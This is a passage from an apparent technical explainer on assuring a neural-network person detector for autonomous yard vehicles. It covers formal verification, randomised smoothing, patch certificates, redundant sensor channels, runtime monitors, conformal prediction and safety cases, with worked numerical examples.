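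Whether the price is worth paying depends on how often people attack. Suppose adversarial training raised the share of people that the yard's network misses in ordinary use from 0.29 to 0.50 percent. That would add 21 misses over the fleet's 10,000 demands a year. If it also cut an attacker's chance of success from 100 to 26 percent, each attempted attack would cause 0.74 fewer misses on average. The two effects balance at

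$$\frac{21}{0.74} \approx 28 \text{ attempts a year}$$

With fewer attempts than that, the training would do more harm than good, assuming the laser scanner is equally likely to catch both kinds of miss.

More computing power will not remove the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90 percent. Reaching human performance with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. When they showed people the attacked images, people also got only about 90 percent right, because the rest no longer looked like their original label. A network whose answer differs from the label on such an image has not necessarily made a mistake, so 100 percent is the wrong target for this test. The current accuracy of 74 percent is still well short of 90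 percent.

### Carrying intervals through a network

If an attack fails, a better one may still succeed. *Formal verification* can prove that no alteration of a given image within a given limit changes the answer.

Consider a network with two inputs and two neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2) \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2)$$

$$\text{score} = h_1 - h_2 - 0.25$$

A positive score means "person". The image has $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.3$, so the neurons give 0.9 and 0.3 and the score is 0.35. The attacker may change each input by up to 0.1. To prove that the score stays positive, a verifier can carry the range of possible values forward:

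1. $x_1$ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and $x_2$ between 0.2 and 0.4.
2. $h_1$ lies between 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 and 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1.
3. $h_2$ lies between 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.
4. The score lies between 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.25 = −0.05 and 1.1 − 0.1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

The lower end is negative, so the proof fails even though the network is safe. The value −0.05 combines the lowest $h_1$, which requires $x_1 = 0.5$, with the highest $h_2$, which requires $x_1 = 0.7$, and no image has both values of $x_1$.

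*Complete search* fixes this by dividing the problem into smaller cases. If $x_1$ is between 0.5 and 0.6, then $h_1$ is at least 0.7 and $h_2$ at most 0.4, so the score is at least 0.05. If $x_1$ is between 0.6 and 0.7, then $h_1$ is at least 0.8 and $h_2$ at most 0.5, and the score is again at least 0.05. The two cases cover every allowed image, so the proof is complete.

If the attacker can instead change each input by 0.2, the image $x_1 = 0.6$, $x_2 = 0.1$ is allowed, and its score is 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.25 = −0.05. This is a counterexample, so further division cannot produce a proof. Given enough time, a complete search always ends in a proof or a counterexample.

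For large networks, verifiers usually split the problem by neuron instead of by input. A ReLU neuron is either off, with an output of 0, or on, with an output equal to its weighted sum. Once the search has fixed the state of every neuron, the network reduces to a weighted sum, which is easy to bound exactly. But $n$ undecided neurons can have up to $2^n$ combinations of states. For 300 neurons that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$, so a verifier needs bounds good enough to rule out most combinations in large groups.

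### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The classic test of these methods is a set of 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and only five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft. When researchers first checked ten properties of these networks, individual queries took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished.

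Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools have now answered all 186 of these queries within a limit of about two minutes each. Forty-seven of the answers were counterexamples, which are unfavourable results.

Across the main part of the competition, the winning tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries. Its results varied greatly with the type of network:

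| Networks | Queries | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Indoor objects, with slight camera movement | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Simplified object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Networks trained for certification | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
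| Traffic sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The VGG-16 result far exceeds the limit of about 10,000 neurons that Bensalem and colleagues reported in 2023. But some of the 18 queries allowed the attacker to change only a single pixel, so the result does not mean that verifiers can now handle any network of that size. The transformers, which use a design common in modern vision systems, had only two or three layers, and the limit on the attacker's changes was 1/255. The object detector is closest to what the yard needs, but it took images of only 52 by 52 pixels, and its designers had replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one.

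The camera movements are interesting because they are physical changes rather than arbitrary changes to pixels, but they are minute. The verification covered shifts of up to a hundredth of a millimetre, which a yard vehicle at 15 kilometres an hour travels in about 2.4 microseconds.

These success rates do not estimate how many ordinary images a verifier could certify, because the tests often left out easy queries or those that an attack had already settled. Ladner and colleagues provide a better guide by reporting results on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for networks trained to be easy to verify. With a limit of 2/255, one network classified 83.5 percent of unaltered images correctly, and a verifier proved that 66.0 percent were both correctly classified and safe from attack. With a limit of 8/255, the figures for the same design fell to 57.2 and 35.5 percent.

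At that limit, the top network on RobustBench scores 93.7 percent on unaltered images and 73.7 percent under attack. The second figure is not quite comparable with the certified network's, which is proven, because it shows only that the attacks tried did not succeed. But the certified network is 36 points less accurate on unaltered images, and the yard could not accept that loss. The gap between proven accuracy and accuracy under attack can be small. For an older certified network on RobustBench, proofs cover 32.24 percent of images and attacks fail on 32.64 percent, so the true robust accuracy lies between the two.

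Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and another tool 94 times. False proofs are the dangerous mistakes, and they are discovered only if somebody knows the right answer or finds a counterexample. One tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, while the next best proved 123. The proposers had removed queries with known counterexamples, so a program that always answered "safe" would have scored the same. The tool that reported 200 proofs gave ten wrong results on other tests, so those proofs deserve some suspicion.

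The runner-up settled 3,108 queries without a recorded mistake. Its developers built it in two months, using Claude, an AI model, to write the code. Users would not have to trust such a program if it wrote out each proof for a small, separate checker to confirm. The organisers hope to require these proofs eventually.

Another weakness is that many verifiers model exact arithmetic, while a vehicle's computer rounds after every operation, and different processors round differently. For an image very close to the boundary between two answers, the vehicle's computer may give an answer that the proof ruled out.

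A proof covers one image and one set of alterations. The yard's owner can extend it statistically by drawing 2,995 images independently from the operational profile. If a verifier proves the detector correct and safe on all of them, the owner can state with 95 percent confidence that the same holds for at least 99.9 percent of images in use. No current method is close to doing this for a full-size detector, and the result would still not cover stickers, fog or anything else outside the stated limit.

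### Voting over noisy copies

*Randomised smoothing* needs only the network's outputs, so it works for networks of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter established the exact form of its guarantee in 2019. The procedure is as follows:

1. Make about 100 copies of the image and add random noise to every value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Run the network on each copy and note the most common answer.
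2. Make a fresh set of 1,000 noisy copies and count the votes for that answer. Reusing the first set would favour whichever answer had been lucky.
3. From the count, calculate a lower confidence bound $p$ on the share of all possible noisy copies that would get this answer.
4. If $p$ is above one half, the majority answer stays the same for every alteration with an $\ell_2$ size below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

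Otherwise, give no certificate.

The function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution, converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, it converts 0.5 into 0 and 0.975 into 1.96.

The formula comes from considering the worst possible network. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and a share $p$ of the cloud gets the right answer. The attacker gains most if a flat boundary separates right answers from wrong ones, at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the image, and the alteration moves the cloud straight towards it. After a move of size $r$, the share with the right answer is still

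$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\big)$$

This falls to one half when $r$ reaches $R$. For any other boundary, the share falls no faster.

Suppose the yard's network detects a person in all 1,000 copies with $\sigma = 0.5$, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. For 99.9 percent confidence, $p$ must satisfy $p^{1000} = 0.001$, which gives $p \approx 0.9931$. The radius is then

$$0.5 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.9931) \approx 0.5 \times 2.46 \approx 1.23$$

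It shrinks quickly when the vote is less clear:

| Copies in which the network detects a person | Certified radius |
|---:|---:|
| 1,000 of 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 970 of 1,000 | 0.82 |
| 600 of 1,000 | 0.06 |

More copies help only slowly. A unanimous vote of 100,000 would raise the radius from 1.23 to 1.91, for a hundred times the work.

If the attacker spreads the alteration evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, a radius of 1.23 allows each value to change by

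$$\frac{1.23}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.0032$$

which is about 0.8 of one grey level. If the attacker concentrates it instead, it is enough to change six values by half the brightness range. A sticker that covers 2 percent of the image and changes each value there by 0.5 has a size of about 27, or 22 times the radius. Even the faint 8/255 alteration has a size of about 12 if it uses its full allowance. The certificate is valid, but it excludes both of these attacks.

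Larger noise increases the radius only if the network can still recognise people through it. Noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ hides most detail, so engineers have to train the network on noisy images or remove the noise from the copies first. Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent of test images at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues reached 71 percent by removing the noise with an image-generating model.

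The confidence level applies to each certificate separately, so at 99.9 percent, a run over 10,000 images could produce about ten false certificates. The vehicle must also draw its noise unpredictably. If the attacker has already altered the scene by more than the radius, the vehicle may still calculate a valid certificate for "empty lane", because the certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable around the image the vehicle received.

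Researchers disagree about how much such certificates are worth. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends them as a minimal requirement for critical uses and as a way out of the endless contest between defences and new attacks. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, respond to this kind of optimism by arguing that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that users may expect more from a "guarantee" than it provides. Both points are right, but they bear on different decisions. A certificate is useful to a developer who wants to stop worrying about faint alterations. The yard's owner would be foolish to approve the vehicles because of one, since neither the thief nor the contractor needs a faint alteration.

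### Certificates against stickers

Patch certificates address stickers directly. They assume that the attacker can change pixels in any way, but only inside one region of limited size. PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) covers parts of the image with blank masks, positioned so that at least one mask hides the whole patch, wherever it is.

The system first classifies the image once with each mask. If all the answers agree, it accepts that answer, because at least one comes from an image without the patch. If some differ from the majority, it takes each masked image that gave a minority answer and adds every mask in turn as a second one. It accepts the minority answer if the second mask never changes it, and otherwise keeps the majority answer.

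To certify an unaltered image, testers check that the network gives the right answer under every pair of masks. With 36 mask positions, they check 36 single masks and 630 pairs. If every answer is right, no patch within the size limit can change the result. The defence rejects a wrong dissenting answer because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right answer. It keeps a right dissenting answer because the first mask already hides the patch in the image that produced it.

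On ImageNet, PatchCleanser correctly classified 83.9 percent of unaltered images and certified 62.1 percent against a square patch covering 2 percent of the image. This guarantee is deterministic and much more relevant to the yard than a radius of 1.23. It does not apply to a second sticker elsewhere in the image, a larger sticker, or a projector that lights the whole scene.

Certification is harder when a worker is far from the camera. In an image 224 pixels wide, a patch over 2 percent of the area is about 32 pixels across. If the camera's view is 60 degrees wide, a worker 1.7 metres tall is only about 33 pixels tall at 10 metres. A mask large enough to hide the patch could then hide the whole worker, so the network would report an empty lane and the certificate would fail. At 2 metres the worker is about 165 pixels tall and the method might work, but a loaded vehicle may no longer be able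 to stop. Smaller masks would suit distant workers better, because a sticker 30 centimetres wide is only about 6 pixels wide at 10 metres. The owner would then need different mask sizes for different distances, and a measurement of distance that the attacker cannot falsify.

### Networks with uncertain weights

A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. Training starts from a prior distribution and shifts probability towards weights that fit the data. In 2020 Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues defined the *probabilistic safety* of such a network as

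$$P_{\text{safe}} = P_w\big(f_w(x) \in S \ \text{ for every } x \in T\big)$$

$T$ is a set of inputs, such as every allowed alteration of one photograph, $S$ is the set of safe outputs, and $w$ is a random draw of the weights. The probability is over the weights only. A draw meets the requirement only if every input in $T$, including the one an attacker would choose, gives an output in $S$.

A network with a single weight shows the calculation. Let the score be $w \times x$, let $x$ lie anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2, and call a score of at least 0.5 safe. For a positive weight, the worst input is 0.8, so the network is safe if $w$ is at least 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If $w$ follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, then

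$$P_{\text{safe}} = P(w \geq 0.625) = \Phi(1.875) \approx 0.97$$

Real networks have too many weights for an exact answer, so Wicker and colleagues choose a box of weights (a range for each weight) and carry intervals for both the weights and the inputs through the network. If the output is safe for the whole box, the probability of the box is a lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$. In the example, the range from 0.7 to 1.3 is safe and has a probability of 87 percent, and adding neighbouring ranges brings the total closer to 97 percent. This is harder with many weights, because a box that leaves out just 0.01 percent of the distribution for each of 10,000 independent weights contains only about 37 percent of the total probability.

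Probabilistic safety is the probability that a single set of weights is safe on every input, so it can be lower than the probability of safety on each input taken separately. Suppose training produces three equally likely sets of weights, and each of three stickers fools a different set. Each sticker fails against the other two sets, so a tester who tries the stickers one at a time would report 67 percent safety. But no set of weights resists all three stickers, so the probabilistic safety is zero. This stricter measure holds even against an attacker who knows which weights the vehicle has drawn.

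The measure can also be too strict, since a vehicle that ran all three networks and took a majority vote would resist all of these stickers. Conversely, if $P_{\text{safe}}$ is above one half, a majority vote over the whole distribution is safe for every input in the set, so the measure can be used to certify a vote even though it describes single draws.

The result depends on the distribution of the weights, which comes from a chosen prior and an approximation, since exact Bayesian training is impractical for large networks. A narrower distribution can raise $P_{\text{safe}}$ without any new evidence. The result covers only the inputs in $T$, and it is not a failure rate. If the yard's owner drew one set of weights for the whole fleet, a $P_{\text{safe}}$ of 97 percent would mean a 3 percent chance that all 50 vehicles were vulnerable to the same attack. If each vehicle drew its own weights,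 the owner should expect one or two vulnerable vehicles, but would not know which.

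## Combining the evidence for the whole system

Tests and certificates for a component are evidence about the yard vehicle's safety only if engineers know how the component's errors affect the vehicle. They have to estimate the probability that the network misses a person from its outputs on single images, combine it with the probability that the laser scanner also misses the person, and then account for attacks. Zhao stresses that safety is a property of the whole system, including backups and human oversight, which no test of a network covers. He considers it an open question how to derive claims about a system rigorously from robustness results.

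### From images to encounters

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, starts from an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. An earlier safety assessment used a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces a failure back to the combinations of events that could cause it. The assessment allowed the sign detector to cause 4 lost warnings in 10,000 flights. Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 because an aircraft encounters two such signs on an average flight.

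The detector examines a series of 12 images, and the system confirms a sign if it appears in enough of them. Suppose three detections are enough, and the detector misses the sign in 30 percent of images. If its errors on different images are independent, the chance of fewer than three detections is

$$0.3^{12} + 12 \times 0.7 \times 0.3^{11} + 66 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3^{10} \approx 0.0002$$

A detector that is wrong on nearly a third of images could therefore barely meet the target. But successive images share the same light, angle and dirt on the lens. If all 12 images always gave the same result, the system would miss 30 percent of signs. Pai also notes that a trained network is deterministic, so it repeats any mistake when given an identical image.

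### Two channels with a shared cause

Suppose retraining has brought the yard's network down to 1 miss in 1,000 people, the same as the laser scanner. If the two channels fail independently, both miss the same person once in a million demands, which is the owner's target. Now suppose that 2 percent of each channel's misses have a cause that defeats both, such as thick fog. The chance that both miss becomes

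$$0.02 \times 0.001 + (0.98 \times 0.001)^2 \approx 0.000021$$

or 21 per million. The fleet would fail to stop for someone about once every five years instead of once a century, and the shared cause accounts for 20 of the 21.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated…*, give a general formula for two channels that each fail with a small probability $p$:

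$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \rho\,p + p^2$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures. A correlation of 0.02 again gives 21 per million. With that correlation, getting back to 1 per million would require each channel to miss no more than 1 person in 20,000. Showing this would take about 60,000 staged meetings without a failure, or seven months of round-the-clock testing instead of ten days.

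A second neural network that uses the same camera would help much less. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and tiny photographs. When both networks were trained on the same images, their errors had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.74. Training them on separate images lowered this only to between 0.57 and 0.66, and using different network designs and starting weights hardly changed it. With a correlation of 0.6, two networks that each miss 1 person in 1,000 would both miss about 600 people per million, so the second network would prevent only 40 percent of the failures.

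These networks made errors on 9 to 34 percent of images, so the correlations may not apply to a good person detector. When Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks to make different mistakes, the correlation fell to zero, but the networks became less accurate. Giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit worked better, but the errors were still not independent. A camera and a laser scanner differ far more than two views of a digit, so their errors in the yard should be less correlated, but this has not yet been measured.

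### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Engineers had the same hope for conventional software. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system runs them all at once and uses the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, they will rarely be wrong at the same time.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of this assumption. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. All 27 then ran on the same million random inputs, and Knight and Leveson compared their answers with those of a thoroughly checked reference program.

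Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of inputs. But according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student allowed for only one of these angles. The student with the most experience of such software also made several of the same mistakes as others, so hiring better programmers would not obviously prevent shared faults.

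Knight and Leveson said that their result might not extend to other programs and did not make N-version programming useless. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out that groups of three programs from this experiment, voting by majority, were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. However, some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs. The average benefit is a good reason to use several versions, but it does not show how reliable a particular group is.

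In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with five AI coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. Across a million inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The programs had to find the smallest circle around three points, but many used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

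Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Most of this reduction came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, although Ron and colleagues regard the result as strong evidence for the method. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each. The worst groups failed 419 times, about as often as a typical faulty program, because voting does not help when two of the three programs share a mistake.

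### Why separate channels fail together

Littlewood and colleagues describe a model, first published by Eckhardt and Lee in 1985, that explains why even programs written in complete isolation tend to fail on the same demands. Some demands are harder than others, and a demand on which one program fails is more likely than average to be a hard one.

Suppose 1 percent of the yard's demands occur in dense fog. In fog each channel misses 1 person in 10, independently of the other, and in clear air neither misses anyone. Each channel then misses 1 person in 1,000 overall, but the chance that both miss is

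$$0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0001$$

This is 100 per million, a hundred times the figure for independent channels, although neither channel affects the other. In general, if $\theta$ is the chance that a channel fails on a given demand, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = (\text{average of }\theta)^2 + \text{variance of }\theta$$

The two channels are independent overall only if every demand is equally hard, which is hardly ever true.

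The formula assumes that the same demands are hard for both channels. Littlewood and Miller later dropped that assumption from the model, with a more encouraging result. If the network missed people only on clear nights and the scanner missed them only in daytime fog, they would never fail together, which is better than failing independently. So when choosing a second channel, the owner should give more weight to whether its weaknesses differ from the first channel's than to its average error rate.

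Even quite different sensors share some weaknesses. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of radar and laser scanners, which can both miss a stationary object because their software does not reliably distinguish it from the background. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds faults that arise before the system combines its sensor data. A software fault can freeze or delay images, and a calibration error can shift everything a sensor detects to the wrong place while the sensor appears to work normally. In the yard, a shared computer, power supply or mounting bracket could disable both channels.

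A wrong requirement can also make both channels fail. If nobody told either team that mechanics lie under trailers, both channels may miss them. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner partly because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that catch errors in requirements. Airbus did use separately written software on its A320.

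### Why testing cannot show independence

A test of 2,995 staged meetings, which is enough for one channel, can hardly distinguish a vehicle whose channels fail together 21 times per million meetings from one whose channels fail independently. The first has a 94 percent chance of showing no joint failures, and the second has a 99.7 percent chance.

In a more extreme example from Butler and Finelli, three programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If they concluded that the programs were independent, they would calculate a failure rate of about 3 in 10 billion hours, more than 300 times too low. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that even if two channels are uncorrelated, showing that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system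 directly.

The yard's 2 percent therefore has to come mainly from engineering analysis. Engineers can list the causes that might defeat both channels and test the worst ones separately. If 1 percent of demands occur in fog, and the vehicle stops in all of 2,995 staged meetings in fog, the testers can say with 95 percent confidence that fog contributes at most

$$0.01 \times 0.001 = 0.00001$$

or 10 joint failures per million demands. Bounding this contribution by testing in ordinary weather would take about 300,000 meetings. The weakness is that the engineers may leave a cause off the list.

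### Adding an attacker

Now suppose an attacker interferes with one demand in 10,000, which is one a year for the fleet, and half of the attacks defeat both channels. This adds

$$0.0001 \times 0.5 = 0.00005$$

or 50 failures per million demands, for a total of about 71. The fleet should expect about seven failures in ten years, and five of them would be deliberate.

The 21 comes from tests and engineering analysis, but the "one in 10,000" is a guess. Attacks would add 600 per million if they happened once a month and 0.5 per million if they happened once a century. Past records would help only a little, because attacks can go unnoticed and a newly published method can suddenly make them more common.

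It is therefore better for the owner to make a separate, conditional claim than to combine the two figures into a single failure rate. For example, the owner could claim that if someone without access to the network's weights puts a printed patch up to 30 centimetres wide on a worker's clothing, the vehicle fails to stop in at most 5 percent of attempts. Fifty-nine staged attempts in which the vehicle always stopped would support this claim at 95 percent confidence, because $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$. The attempts need to use the strongest patches the testers can make, since a real attacker will not choose a patch at random. A certificate can support the same kind of claim, but only for alterations within its limit.

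The owner can then work backwards from the target. If attacks may cause at most 0.5 failures per million demands, and each attempt succeeds at most 5 percent of the time, the tolerable frequency of attacks is

$$\frac{0.0000005}{0.05} = 0.00001$$

or one attempt in ten years. Nobody can prove that attacks will be so rare, but the yard's security staff can say whether it is plausible when dozens of contractors come and go every day. The conditional claim remains valid if attacks become more common, though not if someone invents a better patch.

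### Monitors and fallback controllers

A *runtime monitor* watches a system at work and triggers a response when it detects danger. The response often comes from a *fallback controller*, which is simpler and less capable than the main one but easier to verify. Suppose the monitor catches a share $c$ of the main controller's failures, and the fallback then fails with probability $f$. If the main controller fails with probability $p$, the whole system fails with probability

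$$p \times \big[(1-c) + c \times f\big]$$

With $p$ = 0.001, $c$ = 0.9 and $f$ = 0.01, this is about 109 per million. A perfect fallback would lower it only to 100, because the monitor misses 100 of the 109 failures.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, develop a well-known design of this kind for driverless vehicles. A learned layer drives, and a small safety layer without machine learning supervises it:

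1. The learned layer proposes an action, such as continuing at the present speed.
2. The safety layer checks whether the action satisfies its safety constraints.
3. If it does not, the safety layer sends the constraints back and asks for another proposal.
4. If the new proposal also fails the check, the safety layer takes its own safe action, such as a full stop.

Earlier versions went straight to the full stop, so they often stopped when a small correction would have been enough.

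Bansal and colleagues prove that the chosen action always satisfies the constraints. The proof is short because it assumes the difficult parts: the check never passes an unsafe action, the vehicle always has a safe action available, and the safety layer is working within its stated limits. Engineers should focus on testing these assumptions.

The limits come largely from obstacle detection. The safety layer uses a conventional program that groups laser points into objects. An earlier analysis showed that the program is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance $x$ if the obstacle's height is at least $kx + b$, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the program. Suppose that in the yard $k$ is 0.02 and $b$ is 0.2 metres. The guarantee then covers a person lying on the ground, 30 centimetres high, only within 5 metres. If the vehicle takes half a second to react and then slows by 2 metres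 per second every second, it can stop within 5 metres only from speeds up to about 13 kilometres an hour, so the yard's limit of 15 would be too high for this guarantee.

A safety layer without lane information may also stop for harmless objects beside the vehicle's path. Bansal and colleagues therefore let it use the output of a learned lane detector, which safety standards normally prohibit. They argue this is acceptable if, among other conditions, neither the lane detector nor the learned obstacle detector depends on the other's output. That prevents an error in one from spreading to the other, but both can use the same sensor data, so glare could still cause errors in both at once.

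Other monitors are designed to predict danger. In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) argue that a monitor should forecast violations of a safety requirement instead of looking for errors in a component, since many errors are harmless. For example, a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck will still keep its distance.

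Sharifi and colleagues' monitor forecasts a safety measure, such as how far an aircraft will stray from the centre line of a runway, and raises an alarm if a pessimistic forecast crosses the limit. It needs no access to the component's weights or training data. They found it effective in simulated taxiing and driving. But the forecaster is itself a neural network, so, unlike a verified safety layer, it needs its own evidence of reliability.

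### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* can give a monitor a threshold with a statistical guarantee. Instead of one label, it produces a set of labels that contains the correct one with a stated probability. The simplest form, *split conformal prediction*, works as follows:

1. Collect 999 labelled images that the network has not trained on. These are the *calibration cases*.
2. Give each a score for how badly the network did, such as 1 minus the probability that it gave to the correct label.
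3. Choose an error allowance, such as 1 percent. Sort the scores and take the one ranked $(999 + 1) \times 0.99 = 990$, counting from the smallest. This score is the threshold.
4. For a new image, keep every label whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.93, so the system keeps every label that the network gives a probability of at least 0.07. If the network gives 0.9 to "empty lane" and 0.1 to "person", the system keeps both, and the vehicle brakes. It drives on only if the system keeps "empty lane" and no other label.

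If the new image comes from the same source as the 999, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it has at least a 99 percent chance of being among the lowest 990. If it is, the set contains the correct label. This guarantee holds for any network, but a bad network produces large sets, so the vehicle hardly ever moves.

However, the 99 percent is an average over all images. If 2 percent of the images show a crouching worker, the overall figure could still be 99 percent when the prediction sets contain the correct label for only 60 percent of those images and 99.8 percent of the rest. Engineers can calibrate separately for crouching workers if they have enough images of them. The figure is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 cases, about one calibration set in twenty gives a true error rate of about 1.6 percent or more.

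A shift in conditions voids the guarantee because the new image no longer comes from the same source as the calibration cases. If the yard adds night shifts, high scores may become much more common. Some methods correct the threshold as errors are found, but the yard would have to learn the right answers quickly, and the first errors could injure people. An attack voids the guarantee for the same reason. The attacker looks for an image whose correct label scores above the threshold, so that score's rank is no longer a matter of chance.

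In 2022 Gendler and colleagues combined conformal prediction with randomised smoothing to withstand small alterations. Their method averages each score over many noisy copies of the image, which limits how far an attacker can move it. It then raises the threshold $q$ to allow for the largest possible movement:

$$q' = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q) + r/\sigma\big)$$

Here $r$ is the largest $\ell_2$ alteration allowed and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. With $r$ = 0.25 and $\sigma$ = 0.5, a threshold of 0.93 rises to about 0.976. The system then keeps any label with an average probability of at least 0.024 instead of 0.07, so the vehicle makes more needless stops. The system also has to run the network on many copies of every image.

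In 2024 Yan, Romano and Weng showed that the original guarantee ignored the error from using a limited number of noisy copies. The corrected method kept every possible label on three standard image collections, which made it useless. Their improvements made the label sets up to 17 times smaller, but the guarantee still covers only faint alterations, not stickers.

### A safety case for the yard

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It contains claims about what should be true of the system, evidence in the form of test results, proofs or records, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. Dong and colleagues build such a case by searching systematically for ways each function could go wrong, tracing the hazards to individual components with a fault tree, and giving each component a numerical target.

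A fragment for the yard might look like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A vehicle fails to stop for a person on at most 1 demand in a million. | It fails only if both channels miss or the brakes fail. | Claims 2 to 4, and brake tests | The channels alone give 21 per million. |
| 2. The network misses at most 1 person in 1,000. | It passed a test that matched the operational profile. | 2,995 staged meetings without a miss | The result covers one software version. |
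| 3. The scanner misses at most 1 person in 1,000. | As for the network | A separate test of the same length | Its lens was clean throughout. |
| 4. At most 2 percent of each channel's misses have a shared cause. | The channels use different physical principles, computers and power supplies. | A review of shared causes, and trials in fog | The 2 percent is mostly judgement. |
| 5. A stated patch attack succeeds in at most 5 percent of attempts. | Testers used the strongest patches they could make. | 59 staged attacks without a success | A better patch may exist. |

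In this fragment, the evidence does not support claim 1, even if everything else in the table is right. The owner could improve both channels, remove shared causes of failure, slow the vehicles down or keep people out of some lanes. Without claim 4, someone could have multiplied the two test results and concluded that the vehicle had met its target.

The table also makes the confidence levels easier to check. If claims 2 and 3 each have 95 percent confidence, the risk that at least one test has given false assurance can be as high as 10 percent. To keep the combined risk to 5 percent, each test needs 97.5 percent confidence, which takes about 3,690 meetings without a failure.

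Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance start from a similar claim, that an automated valet parking system must not hit a pedestrian unless the car is stationary. They criticise an earlier safety case for that system because it included no measure of how far to trust its claims. Their continuously updated estimate is meant to provide one.

### AMLAS and UL 4600

Two widely used documents help engineers build such cases. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which the University of York published in 2021, deals with the learned component. It has six stages:

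1. Define the component's role and the system safety requirements that apply to it.
2. Turn those into requirements for the component, such as how far away it must detect a person.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and justify the choices made.
5. Verify the model on data that the developers did not use.
6. Integrate the model into the system and test it there.

Each stage of AMLAS has a pattern for its part of the argument, and engineers who find a problem at one stage return to an earlier one. In the yard, they should discover at stage 3 that nobody filmed crouching workers. AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given, so the owner cannot use it to check whether 1 failure in a million is the right target or whether the scanner shares the network's weaknesses.

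UL 4600, written mainly by Koopman and first published in 2020, covers the whole product, including maintenance and the people who interact with it. It requires a safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision and an independent assessment of that case, and it provides long lists of hazards and pitfalls to consider. It does not prescribe a design or an acceptable failure rate, so following it shows that a company has considered the listed problems but does not show that its answers are good.

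### Critics of safety cases

Leveson, who had run the experiment with Knight, became a leading critic of safety cases. In 2011 she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not, a tendency called *confirmation bias*. She thought safety analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe.

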